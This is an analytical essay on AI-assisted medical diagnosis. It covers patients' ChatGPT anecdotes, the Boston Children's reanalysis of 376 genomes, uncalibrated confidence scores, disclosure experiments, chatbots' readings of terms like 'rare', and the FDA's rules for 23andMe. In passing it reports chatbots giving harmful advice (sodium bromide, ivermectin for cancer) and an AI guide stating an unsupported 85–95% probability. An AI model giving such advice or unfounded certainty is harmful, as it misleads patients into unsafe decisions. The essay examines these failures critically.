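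ChatGPT sent Crystal to people who could check whether it was right. A platelet count is a routine blood test, and a normal result would have been strong evidence against this diagnosis. In the MTHFR case, ChatGPT fitted an explanation to an existing genetic result, and the next step was a supplement. The supplement seemed to work, but the improvement could have had several other causes. Crystal also told her story under her own name, including in a public talk listed in Hard Mode First's *The Sidequest Digest* (2025). Her belief that she might have reached the emergency room too late without ChatGPT is harder to check than the diagnosis, because nobody can observe what she would have done.

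In Lauren Bannon's case, a test confirmed part of ChatGPT's explanation. According to OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026), a specialist had attributed her stiff fingers to a form of rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT suggested Hashimoto's disease, an autoimmune thyroid condition, and told her to ask for a particular antibody test. Her clinician resisted because her other thyroid results were normal. Her antibody level was about six times normal. A scan then found two lumps in her neck, and a biopsy showed cancer.

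The antibody result is much stronger evidence than a recovery, because ChatGPT's suggestion was specific and the result could have been normal. But ChatGPT had suggested Hashimoto's disease, not cancer, and the result does not show that Hashimoto's caused her stiff fingers or her later stomach pain. She benefited because the suggestion led to a test and the test led to a scan, whether or not Hashimoto's explained all her symptoms.

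### Why successes are easier to find

People who recover after taking a vitamin have more reason to post about it than people who feel no different. Suppose 100,000 people with long-lasting symptoms take B12 on a chatbot's advice and it does nothing, but 5% improve within a few months anyway. If 1% of those 5,000 write about their recovery, and one in 10,000 of the others writes about the failure, there will be 50 success stories and about 10 reports of failure. A reader who found all 60 posts might conclude that the advice works five times out of six.

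Stories are selected further after people post them. A dramatic recovery attracts readers and prompts similar stories, as The Decoder reports this one did, and journalists and companies repeat the best ones. OpenAI published Bannon's account and a heart patient's, who also told OpenAI that "ChatGPT saved my life". Both people may be entirely right about their own cases, but hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health every week, so even a very low success rate would give a company stories like theirs.

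Bad outcomes can attract attention too. Michigan Public mentions a man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting down on salt, then consumed sodium bromide and developed paranoia and hallucinations. It also mentions a patient whom an AI advised to try ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, for testicular cancer. Cases in which the chatbot's suggestion made no difference are the least likely to be published. Counting them requires choosing a group of patients before anyone knows the outcome, as in studies that reanalyze a fixed set of unsolved genomes.

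## Reanalysis of 376 unsolved genomes, and the proposal that patients do it themselves

In June 2026, NEJM AI published a study that, unlike viral success stories, began with a fixed group of people. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI used a language model to reexamine the genetic data of 376 people whose illnesses specialists had failed to explain. Doctors then confirmed diagnoses in 18 of them (4.8%).

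Some accounts of the work omit that 376 genomes were reanalyzed. A moderator of the health forum HIFA, responding to Najeeb (2026) in *18 children had illnesses so rare doctors were stumped*, objects that The Independent left this number out and that "18/376 is not so impressive as 18/18". OpenAI's *Boston Children’s uses AI to unlock new diagnoses*, a customer page from three weeks before the study, advertises more than 40 diagnoses, which may include cases from outside the study.

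### How the reanalysis worked

A genome that doesn't lead to a diagnosis today may lead to one later, because researchers keep linking new genes to diseases and laboratories keep reclassifying variants. Geneticists use the term "reanalysis" for examining stored data again. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a reanalysis done with o3 Deep Research, a model that searches the literature before it answers.

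For each case, the team prepared a packet with the patient's age and gender, standard codes for the symptoms, and sometimes a clinician's notes. The packet also included a table of variants, listing each one's rarity, predicted effect on the protein, ClinVar class and data quality. Most packets covered the child and both parents, which made it possible to identify variants that were new in the child.

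The work took place at the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research at Boston Children's Hospital, and much of it came before the model received any data. The center's director, Alan Beggs, explains in OpenAI's recorded discussion *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) that a genome produces a table of perhaps 500,000 rows. Analysts remove the common variants, which leaves several thousand and sometimes 10,000. This filtering probably matters a good deal. *aiDIVA*, which describes a different diagnostic system, warns that putting all of a patient's protein-coding variants into a prompt often makes a language model perform worse.

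The team asked the model for the most plausible genetic explanation and the evidence behind it, so that a reviewer could check the reasoning. At least two people then judged each candidate by the criteria laboratories use to classify variants. A candidate counted as a diagnosis only if the variant was classified as "pathogenic" or "likely pathogenic", a certified laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team gave the family the result.

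Two cases show how much depended on these later steps. In a child with early psychosis, the table listed no variant that explained the illness, but it contained a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22. The model linked them to the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems and proposed that a piece of the chromosome was missing. Genome sequencing confirmed this. In the other case, the model linked a small deletion in the gene S1PR1 to a patient's vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment. It proposed that the altered protein reduces pigment production and helps immune cells persist in the skin. Catherine Brownstein, one of the lead researchers, was doubtful at first but found papers that supported the pathway. The link still needs to be tested in experiments, and the team did not count it among the 18 diagnoses. A patient who read both explanations at home would have had little basis for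 telling which one sequencing would confirm and which would remain a hypothesis.

### The 18 diagnoses

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% (4.9–17.6) |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% (1.8–16.0) |
| Sudden unexpected death in children | 200 | 2 | 1.0% (0.1–3.6) |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% (1.7–40.5) |
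| Total | 376 | 18 | 4.8% (2.9–7.5) |

The yields partly reflect how often a single gene causes each condition. The early psychosis figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 15 cases.

Seven of the 18 were "rediscoveries". Another team had already made the diagnosis, but it was missing from the Boston researchers' records. Without these seven, the yield is 11 of 376, or 2.9%. The rediscoveries are some evidence that the method works, since the model's answer matched other specialists' diagnosis. They also show that a diagnosis can exist and still not reach the people looking for it, a problem that has little to do with AI.

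The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the diagnoses required a language model. Microsoft's *Talos* describes an open-source program that filters variants by inheritance pattern and by what two public databases currently list. Among 4,735 people still undiagnosed after earlier tests, the program led to 241 new diagnoses in 238 people, which Microsoft reports as a 5.1% yield. *Automated reanalysis of genomic data for rare disease diagnostics at scale* (2026), the paper on the program, attributes 109 of the 241 to better analysis and the rest to new knowledge about genes and variants.

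The similar yields do not show that the two tools are equally good. Specialists had already reviewed many of the Boston cases several times, so those cases were probably harder. But a yield of about 5% does not by itself show that the language model contributed something simpler software could not. Researchers would have to run both tools on the same patients to find out.

### What a confidence score of 85 means

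The Boston team first tested the method on patients with known diagnoses. The model found the correct gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 people with various rare conditions. It was right both times in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. In a third group, of 15 cases, it named the right gene every time and both harmful copies in 12.

The model also gave each answer a confidence score. The minimum score for each case (presumably the lower of the two runs) averaged 85.6 when the model was consistently correct and 42.1 when its answer was wrong or unknown. The scores therefore ranked answers well, and the reviewers used them to decide which candidates to examine first. But OpenAI states that they "were not calibrated probabilities", so an answer with a score of 85 did not necessarily have an 85% chance of being right.

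The two averages could not have shown calibration anyway. They give the typical score for each outcome, but a reader needs the likely outcome for a given score. The following figures are invented but closely match the study's averages. They describe 400 solved cases, where the tool is right 80% of the time, and 400 unsolved cases, where it is right 5% of the time.

| Score | Solved cases: right answers | Share right | Unsolved cases: right answers | Share right |
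|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 272 of 280 | 97% | 17 of 55 | 31% |
| 60 | 48 of 64 | 75% | 3 of 79 | 4% |
| 30 | 0 of 56 | 0% | 0 of 266 | 0% |

In both groups, right answers score 85.5 on average and wrong answers score 42. The ranking is also equally good, with an AUROC of about 0.93 in each group. But an answer with a score of 90 is almost certainly right in the first group and probably wrong in the second.

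The difference comes entirely from the starting odds. In this example, 85% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones score 90, so a score of 90 multiplies the odds of being right by 8.5. That raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 34 to 1 for the solved cases, and from 1 to 19 to 8.5 to 19 for the unsolved ones. If the yields in the Boston study are a fair guide to how often the model was right, a score of 90 would mean a 49% chance of being right in the neurodevelopmental group, where the starting chance was 10%, and an 8% chance in the sudden death group, where it was 1%.

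Moving from solved to unsolved cases is likely to be worse than a change in the odds alone, because the scores may also work differently. The team had used the solved cases to improve its prompts, and these cases, like the classified variants in EVEE's tests, already had enough evidence to settle the answer. *aiDIVA* reports that its system ranked the causal variant in its top three in 97.4% of cases when most of the variants already had entries in disease databases, while a version that used no information from those databases did so in 83.9%.

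In an unsolved case, the true cause may not be in the table. The Boston study did not systematically examine several kinds of variant, including repeated stretches of DNA and changes present in only some of the body's cells. If the true cause is missing, a model could still give a high score to the best candidate in the table.

### Testing a tool's calibration

To test calibration, a researcher groups a tool's answers by stated confidence and checks how many in each group are right. A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. For the invented solved cases, the gaps are 7.1, 15 and 30 percentage points, so the error is

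0.70 × 7.1 + 0.16 × 15 + 0.14 × 30 = 11.6 points

For the unsolved cases it is 39.2 points. A developer could correct the scores by replacing each 90 with 31%, but the corrected scores would be wrong for a group of patients with different odds.

A fair test on unsolved genomes would be slow. Researchers would have to record the scores in advance and hide them from the people judging the candidates. In the Boston study, the reviewers could see the scores. If they worked harder on high-scoring candidates, they were more likely to confirm them, making the scores look more accurate than they were. Some candidates that reviewers reject today may also turn out to be right in a few years. The test would also need many patients. With only 55 answers at a score of 90, as in the invented example, the 31% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

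Recent research on medical images suggests that language models' stated confidence can be improved but remains unreliable where it would be most useful. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested a method that cut expected calibration error by an average of 40% on questions about medical images. The same cut would reduce the 39.2-point error in the example to about 24 points, which is still large. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that stated confidence did not meaningfully separate right answers from wrong ones on questions requiring several steps of clinical reasoning. It tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and larger models may well do better. However, confidence is harder to calibrate on an open question such as "what is causing this child's illness?", because an answer can be partly right.

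### The work that false leads create

The Boston researchers did not measure how much time reviewers spent on wrong candidates, and OpenAI's account does not say how many they rejected. According to Beggs, the model usually listed "anywhere from two to half a dozen" variants per case, and sometimes none was right. For 376 cases, that makes roughly 750 to 2,260 candidates, or between 42 and 125 for each diagnosis.

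At an hour per candidate, a diagnosis would take one to three weeks of an expert's working time. Experts can probably dismiss many candidates faster, but Brownstein describes spending several hours on some variants before ruling them out. Anthony (2026) reports in *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* that the AI helped specialists sift each case in six to ten minutes. That figure is a poor guide to the total time, because checking the output may take much longer than producing it.

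Talos's developers designed it to address this problem. In tests on 1,089 patients, it returned about 1.3 candidates per patient and still found 90% of the diagnoses it was designed to find. Assuming the same rate in the larger group, reviewers read about 26 candidates for each new diagnosis. After the first pass, Talos reports a variant only when the evidence has changed, which reduced the monthly load to one variant per 200 patients.

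Another project at Boston Children's filtered out most of the false leads before the patients' clinicians were involved. Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care*, started with 62,637 variants from 2,144 patients whose original reports had listed nothing. A scoring program and two rounds of human review reduced these to findings in 42 patients. The clinicians strongly suspected that the variant was the cause in 33 of the 42. Someone who runs a reanalysis at home may receive the unfiltered candidates, each with an explanation and perhaps citations.

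### The case for patient-led reanalysis

The genetics researchers Finlayson and Rehm argue that patients will inevitably start reanalyzing their own genomes. They want an accredited body to interpret the results, and they want privacy norms and a way to add the results to the medical record.

The prediction is plausible. The father who tried to reclassify his child's STRC variant had done part of this work with an AI agent, for less than $100. Preparing a whole genome is harder, but may not always be necessary. Suyash Shringarpure, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the Boston study, hopes a future model will accept a complete, uncurated genome file and medical record. The Manton Center is building a tool that Brownstein wants to make "accessible to everyone".

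In its account of the study, OpenAI says the research is not evidence that patients should use its models to diagnose disease. But NBC News Clone's *AI helped diagnose 18 children whose rare diseases had stumped doctors* quotes the company's head of health, Ashley Alexander, who did not want people to miss what is possible even with "the version of ChatGPT that's in their pocket today". In the study, the model worked from curated data and specialists checked its output, which is quite different from a patient using ChatGPT on a phone.

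Patients have good reason to want more reanalysis than they get. At Boston Children's, doctors had mentioned reanalysis in the notes of 4,975 patients, but only 15% of those patients had received it. Rockowitz and colleagues also cite a survey in which one of 28 laboratories did any automated reanalysis. *Genomics workforce views on automating genomic reanalysis* reports that clinics often depend on patients to get a new referral, so a family can miss a diagnosis because nobody told them to come back.

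An accredited step would supply the review that made the Boston results trustworthy, but later in the process. In the program that Rockowitz and colleagues describe, patients learn about a specific variant only after a laboratory has confirmed it. In patient-led reanalysis, they read about a candidate variant and its mechanism before the review. By the time an expert says the variant is still a VUS, a family may have spent weeks believing they know the cause. Accreditation can keep a wrong classification out of the record, but it can't stop someone from acting on it before the review.

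Privacy is also harder to protect at home. The Boston team removed identifying details and kept the data within approved systems. A person who uploads a raw genome to a commercial service also discloses information about parents, siblings and children, who may not have agreed.

The seven rediscoveries are a good argument for a way to get patients' findings into the medical record. If specialists' diagnoses can fail to reach other institutions, a diagnosis that a patient helped to find could easily be lost too. The record would also need to be updated when findings are downgraded, not only when new ones are made. Of the 440 patients at Boston Children's whose doctors had requested a laboratory reanalysis in the previous six years, 76 received a changed report. In 12 of these, the laboratory had downgraded or removed at least one variant. A patient who asks an AI tool to find the cause of an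 illness is unlikely to discover that the evidence for an existing finding has weakened.

### Objections from clinics and from patients

Clinics might reasonably fear the extra work. Suppose 1,000 families each bring in their tool's best candidate and 5% are right. The clinic would have to examine 950 wrong candidates to confirm 50 diagnoses, and that assumes the families' tools do as well as the Boston team's. A clinic could use Talos's rule and review a submission only if it includes evidence that has appeared since the last report. This would remove many false leads but also turn away patients whose first analysis had missed something. In the Talos study, better analysis accounted for 45% of the new diagnoses.

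In the Boston program, laboratory reanalysis was free for the patient, but if the patient had already used it, the doctor had to ask the insurer to approve a test for a new variant. A family that used its free reanalysis on a chatbot's wrong candidate could therefore find it harder to get a promising one checked later.

Patient-led reanalysis might help people whose doctors refuse to reopen their case, but it could widen existing gaps. White, non-Hispanic patients at Boston Children's were more likely to have had a doctor-requested reanalysis than patients in other racial and ethnic groups (9% versus 5%). A tool that anyone can use would bypass the doctor's decision, but the families best able to use it are probably those with the time, technical skill and confidence to challenge a hospital. The Manton Center already offers a compromise in which patients can refer themselves without a doctor's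 permission and experts still do the review.

Hospitals and laboratories could instead run automated reanalysis for everyone, including patients who never ask. A monthly pass with Talos costs only a few cents per group of patients. But because Talos returns so few candidates, it must leave out some real ones. It tended to miss variants in recessive diseases that had no support in ClinVar and that human analysts had classified using other evidence, such as a harmful variant on the other copy of the gene. The child's STRC variant closely fits that description, so automated reanalysis might not have flagged it, and the father would still have had a reason to search for himself.

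## Warnings and words for uncertainty: the 500-person disclosure experiment

A family that reanalyzes a child's genome at home has no team of reviewers to reject weak candidates, so it depends more on the tool's disclosures about its limits, its uncertainty and the status of its claims. In most chatbots, the disclosure is a line such as "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. In a 2026 experiment with 500 American adults, Zhou and colleagues tested whether fuller information works better.

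### Five groups and one set of conversations

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group of 116 people saw only the usual line. The other four read a series of cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the AI's reply. Two of these groups read about risks from a general list of harms from language models, and the other two read about risks from a list written for public health. One group in each pair also read about how the errors arise, for example that a language model generates text by probability and often can't trace a statement to a source.

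Everyone then clicked through the same five scripted conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2. In one, a person asked about a blood test that showed slightly high blood sugar and a doctor's summary that mentioned "pre-diabetes". The AI explained the term and suggested discussing the result at the next appointment.

Finally, participants rated their trust in AI for health information, their comfort using a chatbot or a search engine for each kind of question, and their confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot. The table gives the effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary.

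| Comparison | Trust in AI | Confidence about when to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cards vs. the usual line | −0.45 (p < 0.001) | −0.14 (p = 0.23) |
| Health-specific vs. general risks | −0.26 (p = 0.02) | +0.06 (p = 0.69) |
| With vs. without an account of how errors arise | −0.21 (p = 0.07) | −0.06 (p = 0.77) |

The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. About two-thirds of the people who saw only the usual line trusted AI more than the average person who read the cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general cards did, although the general cards also used health examples.

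Adding the account of how errors arise may have lowered trust slightly. The main test fell just short of statistical significance, and a second test just reached it (p = 0.046). The account had no detectable effect on confidence, which was already high with the usual line alone (3.97 out of 5) and so had limited room to rise.

### Lower trust and better judgment

Trust is an attitude toward a tool as a whole, but users decide whether to rely on each answer. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a warning makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Over 1,000 answers, they reject 90 more right ones and 10 more wrong ones. The warning does more good than harm only if following a wrong answer is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. That may be true of advice to stop cancer treatment, but probably not of an explanation of "pre-diabetes".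 If the AI is right only 55% of the time, following a wrong answer has to be only about 1.2 times as bad, so a general warning makes more sense for questions the AI often gets wrong.

The experiment cannot show whether the cards helped people tell good answers from bad ones, because participants made no decision about a real result and nobody scored their judgments as right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that feeling confident about deciding when to use a chatbot is different from deciding well.

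They nonetheless describe the cards as a way to correct miscalibrated trust. Their evidence is that people who knew least about language models trusted them most, and that the cards brought these people's trust closer to that of the better informed. This is suggestive, but the better informed may also trust AI too much or too little. Participants also rated the importance of each risk shortly before they rated their trust, which may have prompted some to answer more cautiously.

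Participants' written comments help explain why lower trust did not bring more confidence. One wrote that "we can and should verify all important information before acting", but few said what they would verify or how. Some misunderstood the examples. One person took a privacy example to mean that the AI could retrieve a real patient's medical records. Another paid $20 a month for ChatGPT and thought this was why the replies looked worse than the ones they were used to.

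Average confidence stayed about the same, but the cards raised confidence among participants who knew more about language models and not among the rest. The researchers had tested this knowledge with two questions. By a rough calculation from the reported slope, the cards raised confidence by about 0.3 points among people who answered both correctly and lowered it by about 0.6 points among those who got both wrong. The drop could be an improvement, because the people who knew least were the most confident when they saw only the usual line, but only a test of their decisions could show whether it was.

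Confidence also fell among people who dislike analytical thinking. These were two of ten exploratory comparisons in the paper. The link between knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) remains significant after a strict correction for ten tests, but the link between thinking style and confidence (p = 0.019) does not.

### Showing people how a tool fails

Showing people a tool's weakness might teach them more than describing it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), tried this with 418 adults in the UK. Participants saw an AI's results for 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score. The reliability score was low when the image differed from those the AI had learned from.

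Participants had received one of five briefings beforehand. The simplest contained no examples. Three others added two confident results, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fullest included one of each and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's answer.

People who had seen the demonstration trusted the individual results slightly more than people who had seen no examples (73 against 67 on a 100-point scale). They also estimated the AI's accuracy about 6 points higher. This doesn't show that admitting a weakness makes a tool seem honest, because the two groups also differed in whether they saw examples. Compared with people who saw one confident and one unconfident result but no demonstration, the difference in trust was only about 2 points and could easily be chance.

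Participants' trust did not come to match the AI's performance more closely over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, because the researchers did not reveal the correct diagnoses, so participants had little to learn from.

Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the briefing. This is partly a result of how they measured calibration, mainly as the distance between a person's trust and the AI's performance on that person's set of cases. Two people who gave identical ratings could therefore get different calibration scores because they saw different sets. For the trust ratings, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the briefing added 5.4%, a much smaller difference than for calibration.

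Unlike the cards in the American experiment, the demonstration did not lower trust. This may be because the cards described harmful answers, while the demonstration showed a technical weakness partway through a long introduction that also covered the benefits of medical AI. Neither study found that disclosure in general made people better at deciding when to rely on the AI, and neither had participants act on its output.

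### What chatbots mean by "rare"

AI tools also express uncertainty through ordinary words such as "rare" and "likely". The European Commission has fixed the meanings of some of these words for side effects in drug leaflets. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) compared these definitions with the numbers that four chatbots gave in March 2025. The lay readings in the table are pooled averages from a review of 33 studies, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021).

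| Term | Official meaning | Average chatbot reading | Average lay reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 36.2% | 58.7% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 64.8% | 60.1% |

The averages support a milder conclusion than Jackson and colleagues' warning that chatbots may amplify patients' misunderstandings. For "rare", "uncommon" and "common", the chatbots' numbers fell between the official meaning and the lay one, so a typical reader who accepted them would end up closer to the official range. That reader would still be far off, since the chatbots' figure of 4.2% for "rare" is 42 times the official upper limit.

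The chatbots also disagreed with each other. For "common", Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates averaged 16.5% and Gemini 2.0's averaged 65.5%. Newer models may do better. "Common" can mean more than 10% in everyday English, but its different meaning in leaflets matters when someone asks a chatbot to explain one.

The four chatbots often gave no number unless the researchers required one. ChatGPT-4o gave none in 93.5% of its replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30.9%. Anxious wording in the question multiplied the odds of a reply without a number by 4.6, and a more severe condition multiplied them by 3.3. The questions asked only what a word means, not for a probability that a chatbot might not know and might be right to withhold. Most patients seem to want numbers. Andreadis and colleagues found that a majority preferred them, alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 groups surveyed.

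### One risk in three formats

Suppose that someone with a high cholesterol result asks a chatbot about a drug, and 2% of the people who take it get muscle pain within a year. The chatbot could put this in several ways (the drug and the figure are invented):

- Muscle pain is a common side effect of this drug.
- Within a year, 2% of people who take this drug get muscle pain.
- Within a year, 20 of every 1,000 people who take this drug get muscle pain.

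The first sentence is correct by the European definition but would probably mislead most readers. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomized trials of drug information. People who read "common" estimated the risk about 35 percentage points higher than people who read a number. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026) reports a study of 120 people taking statins (cholesterol drugs), in which the average estimates were 34.2% for "common" and 8.1% for the equivalent number.

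People can read a number and still not understand the risk. In the trials that reported accuracy, only 9% to 50% of people who had read a number gave the correct figure when asked for the risk. But people given numbers said they were more willing to take the drug, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale for common side effects. Most of them were imagining that they had been prescribed the drug, so the effect on real patients is less certain.

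The percentage and the count seem to give much the same impression, since Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) report strong evidence in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that a risk feels equally large in either format. The same risk can also be written as "1 in 50", but people perceive risks in that form as larger.

The evidence is less clear on which format people understand best. Part 1 of the same review (2025) found conflicting results on whether people identify or remember percentages better than counts. In *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients* (2018), 61% to 65% of patients understood counts out of a small number, such as 1 in 5, but only 36% said they understood counts out of a large number. "2 in 100" may therefore be better than "20 in 1,000", and it avoids the alarm that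 "1 in 50" can cause.

A chatbot can also combine a word with a number. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* (2020) found that people estimated risks more accurately when given both than when given words alone, especially when the risk was low. One of the trials pooled by Büchter and colleagues suggested that the word can still pull readers away from the number. Putting the number first may help, as *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) cites evidence that readers' interpretations then vary less.

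Whatever the format, a statement of risk should specify a group of people and a period of time. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013) criticizes the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify the group, and recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" instead. If that rate stayed constant, about 65 of the 100 would have diabetes after ten years, so a reader who took 10% for a lifetime risk would greatly underestimate it. The scripted answer in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues included no number or period, only the statement that "many people with pre-diabetes never progress to type 2".

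An unsupported number is worse than a vague word, even if the number is clear. The AI-written guide to the child's STRC variant gave a probability of 85% to 95% that the gene was the cause, without showing a calculation. The European list of terms includes "not known" for frequencies that nobody can estimate from the available data, and a chatbot explaining a VUS will often need a similar phrase.

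### Unread warnings and lost help

A warning can fail because people ignore it, or because they take it so seriously that they give up a useful tool. There is little evidence on ignored warnings. Every group in the American experiment saw some kind of warning, so the results cannot show whether the usual disclaimer has any effect. The risk cards were hard to skip because participants were asked to rate each one after a five-second delay. Few people would tolerate that in a product they use every day, and the experiment did not test whether the effect lasted. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory survey of 52 people, one respondent said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and increased their confidence in it, but the sample is too small to show how common that reaction is.

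The evidence that warnings can put people off is stronger. After reading the cards, participants shifted their preference from chatbots toward search engines for medical questions and for help living with a condition (*d* of about −0.3 for each), but not for emotional companionship. Switching to a search engine may not leave people worse off, since people in the Oxford trial who used their ordinary sources named more relevant conditions than the chatbot users did. But it could hurt someone who can't reach a doctor and needs a report put into plain language. The experiment measured how comfortable people felt, so it doesn't show how many would have stopped using a chatbot.

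Telling people what to do about a risk may reduce both problems. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they came with advice on how to respond. For a low anion gap, the warning could be "Nobody has measured your albumin, so this cause is a guess. An albumin test would check it." Readers could then tell which claim is weak and still use the rest of the answer. The warning would also change from one result to the next, so people may be slower to start ignoring it. But the model would have to identify its unsupported claims, and it may fail in the cases where the warning matters most. Regulators would also find this kind of warning harder to require than a fixed notice.

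Researchers could test such a warning by giving people realistic results with a mix of right and wrong AI explanations. One group would see the usual disclaimer, another the specific warning, and a third no warning. A useful warning would reduce how often people act on wrong explanations much more than how often they act on right ones. For a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), researchers should also record whether people still call the result uncertain after reading the explanation, and whether they would change their medical care because of it.

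## Rules for consumer genetic tests, and a standard for AI explanations

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has already required the consumer genetic testing company 23andMe to test whether lay people understand its explanations. The resulting rules are the closest existing model for AI explanations of genetic results.

### From a warning letter to authorization

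By November 2013, 23andMe's website offered reports on 254 diseases and conditions. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) ordered the company to stop marketing the service immediately. FDA considered the test a medical device because 23andMe promoted it for uses that included preventing disease. The company had no authorization to sell it. More than five years after sales began, FDA still had no assurance that the test worked.

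The agency worried partly about wrong results. A false alarm about BRCA could lead a woman to have preventive surgery, and a false all-clear could hide a real risk. The agency also feared that people would misunderstand their results or act on them alone, for example by changing their dose of the blood thinner warfarin.

Critics accepted the first worry more readily than the second. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *The FDA and 23andMe* considered FDA's position justified while the results might be inaccurate, but asked what would follow once they were accurate. The magazine Reason doubted that customers would act so rashly. 23andMe's *Study Finds That Learning of Genetic Health Risks Drives Preventive Action* (2026) gives the critics some support, since it describes positive steps that customers took after learning of a serious genetic risk. But the company ran the study itself, on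 people who had agreed to take part in research, and the study concerned established risks, so it provides little evidence about what people do after a wrong or uncertain result.

In April 2017, FDA authorized 23andMe's reports on ten conditions, including Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and set rules for any similar test. The rules, published in full in FDA's *Medical Devices; Immunology and Microbiology Devices; Classification of the Genetic Health Risk* (2017), require a company to tell users that the test doesn't cover every relevant variant, that lifestyle and environment also matter, and that they should not use the result to make medical decisions. The company must also explain how to reach a genetic counselor.

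The test must read each reported genotype correctly at least 99% of the time. If a variant is rare, most positive reports can still be wrong. Suppose 100 of 40,000 people carry a variant, and the test finds 99% of carriers but wrongly reports the variant in 1% of everyone else. It would find 99 carriers and wrongly flag 399 other people, so 80% of its positive reports would be wrong. The rules therefore also require the company to publish the share of positive reports that are right.

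A correct reading of the DNA says nothing about disease, so there is a separate requirement for risk. The company must calculate it where the data allow, from

*R*/(1 − *R*) = *LR* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the risk before the test, *R* is the risk after it, and *LR* is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the result multiplies the odds. If the starting risk is 1% and the likelihood ratio is 3, the risk rises to about 2.9%. At a minimum, the likelihood ratio must be significantly above 1. A VUS could not meet this requirement, because nobody has shown that it changes the risk.

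The 2017 rules also excluded prenatal testing, drug response and cancer results that might lead to risky treatment. FDA later allowed some of these tests separately. In 2018, it authorized a report on three BRCA variants, according to *23andMe Health Report Concerns Linger* (2019).

These limits apply only to the results 23andMe reports. The test covers more than 500,000 variants, but the ten original reports used fewer than 20. A customer who downloads the raw data and gives it to an AI tool can get explanations of variants that never had to meet the 99% requirement.

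### How FDA tested comprehension

The company also had to show that lay people understood its reports. Under the rules, participants must vary in age and education, have no experience of the test, and answer in a limited time. They must choose the correct answer at least 90% of the time for each concept, though the FDA may accept other criteria.

According to FDA's decision summary, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, 23andMe recruited people for the study at six places in the United States and randomly assigned each person to one of seven sample reports. They answered questions with the report in front of them, so the study measured whether they could find and understand the information, not whether they remembered it.

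| Concept | Average across reports | Lowest-scoring report |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | 91.4% | 88.1% |
| Purpose of the test | 90.1% | 84.3% |
| Limitations | 90.9% | 86.1% |
| Relevance of ethnicity | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| Meaning of the results | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| Other risk factors | 92.0% | 87.3% |
| Inheritance | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| Appropriate follow-up | 91.4% | 84.3% |

Every concept's average score met the 90% threshold, but each concept fell below it on at least one report. Of the 48 individual scores, 14 were below 90%. 23andMe (2022) later told a National Academies audience that it had "consistently met" the threshold for each concept, which is true here only of the averages.

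The score of 73.3% came from a report with a mixed message. It told readers that they had one variant linked to G6PD deficiency, which can cause anemia, and that they were not at risk themselves but their children might be. By contrast, everyone understood what a report with no variants meant. 23andMe promised to add more explanation to the G6PD report's list of common questions, but the summary doesn't mention a retest. A VUS report also has a mixed message, because the laboratory has found a variant but doesn't know whether it matters.

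The results also exclude 70 of the 764 participants because they had not read or scrolled through the report. Including them would have lowered the average for "purpose of the test" below 90% if they had scored less than about 89%. Excluding them makes sense for judging the text, but some real customers won't read the report either.

A pass mark also depends on the questions. In an earlier study of sample genetic reports, people answered an average of 79.1% of questions correctly (Ostergren, 2015), but the reports and questions were different, so the result is not directly comparable with 23andMe's. More importantly, 23andMe's study tested only whether people understood correct reports, whereas a chatbot's explanation may be wrong even if the reader understands it perfectly.

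### US rules for AI tools in December 2026

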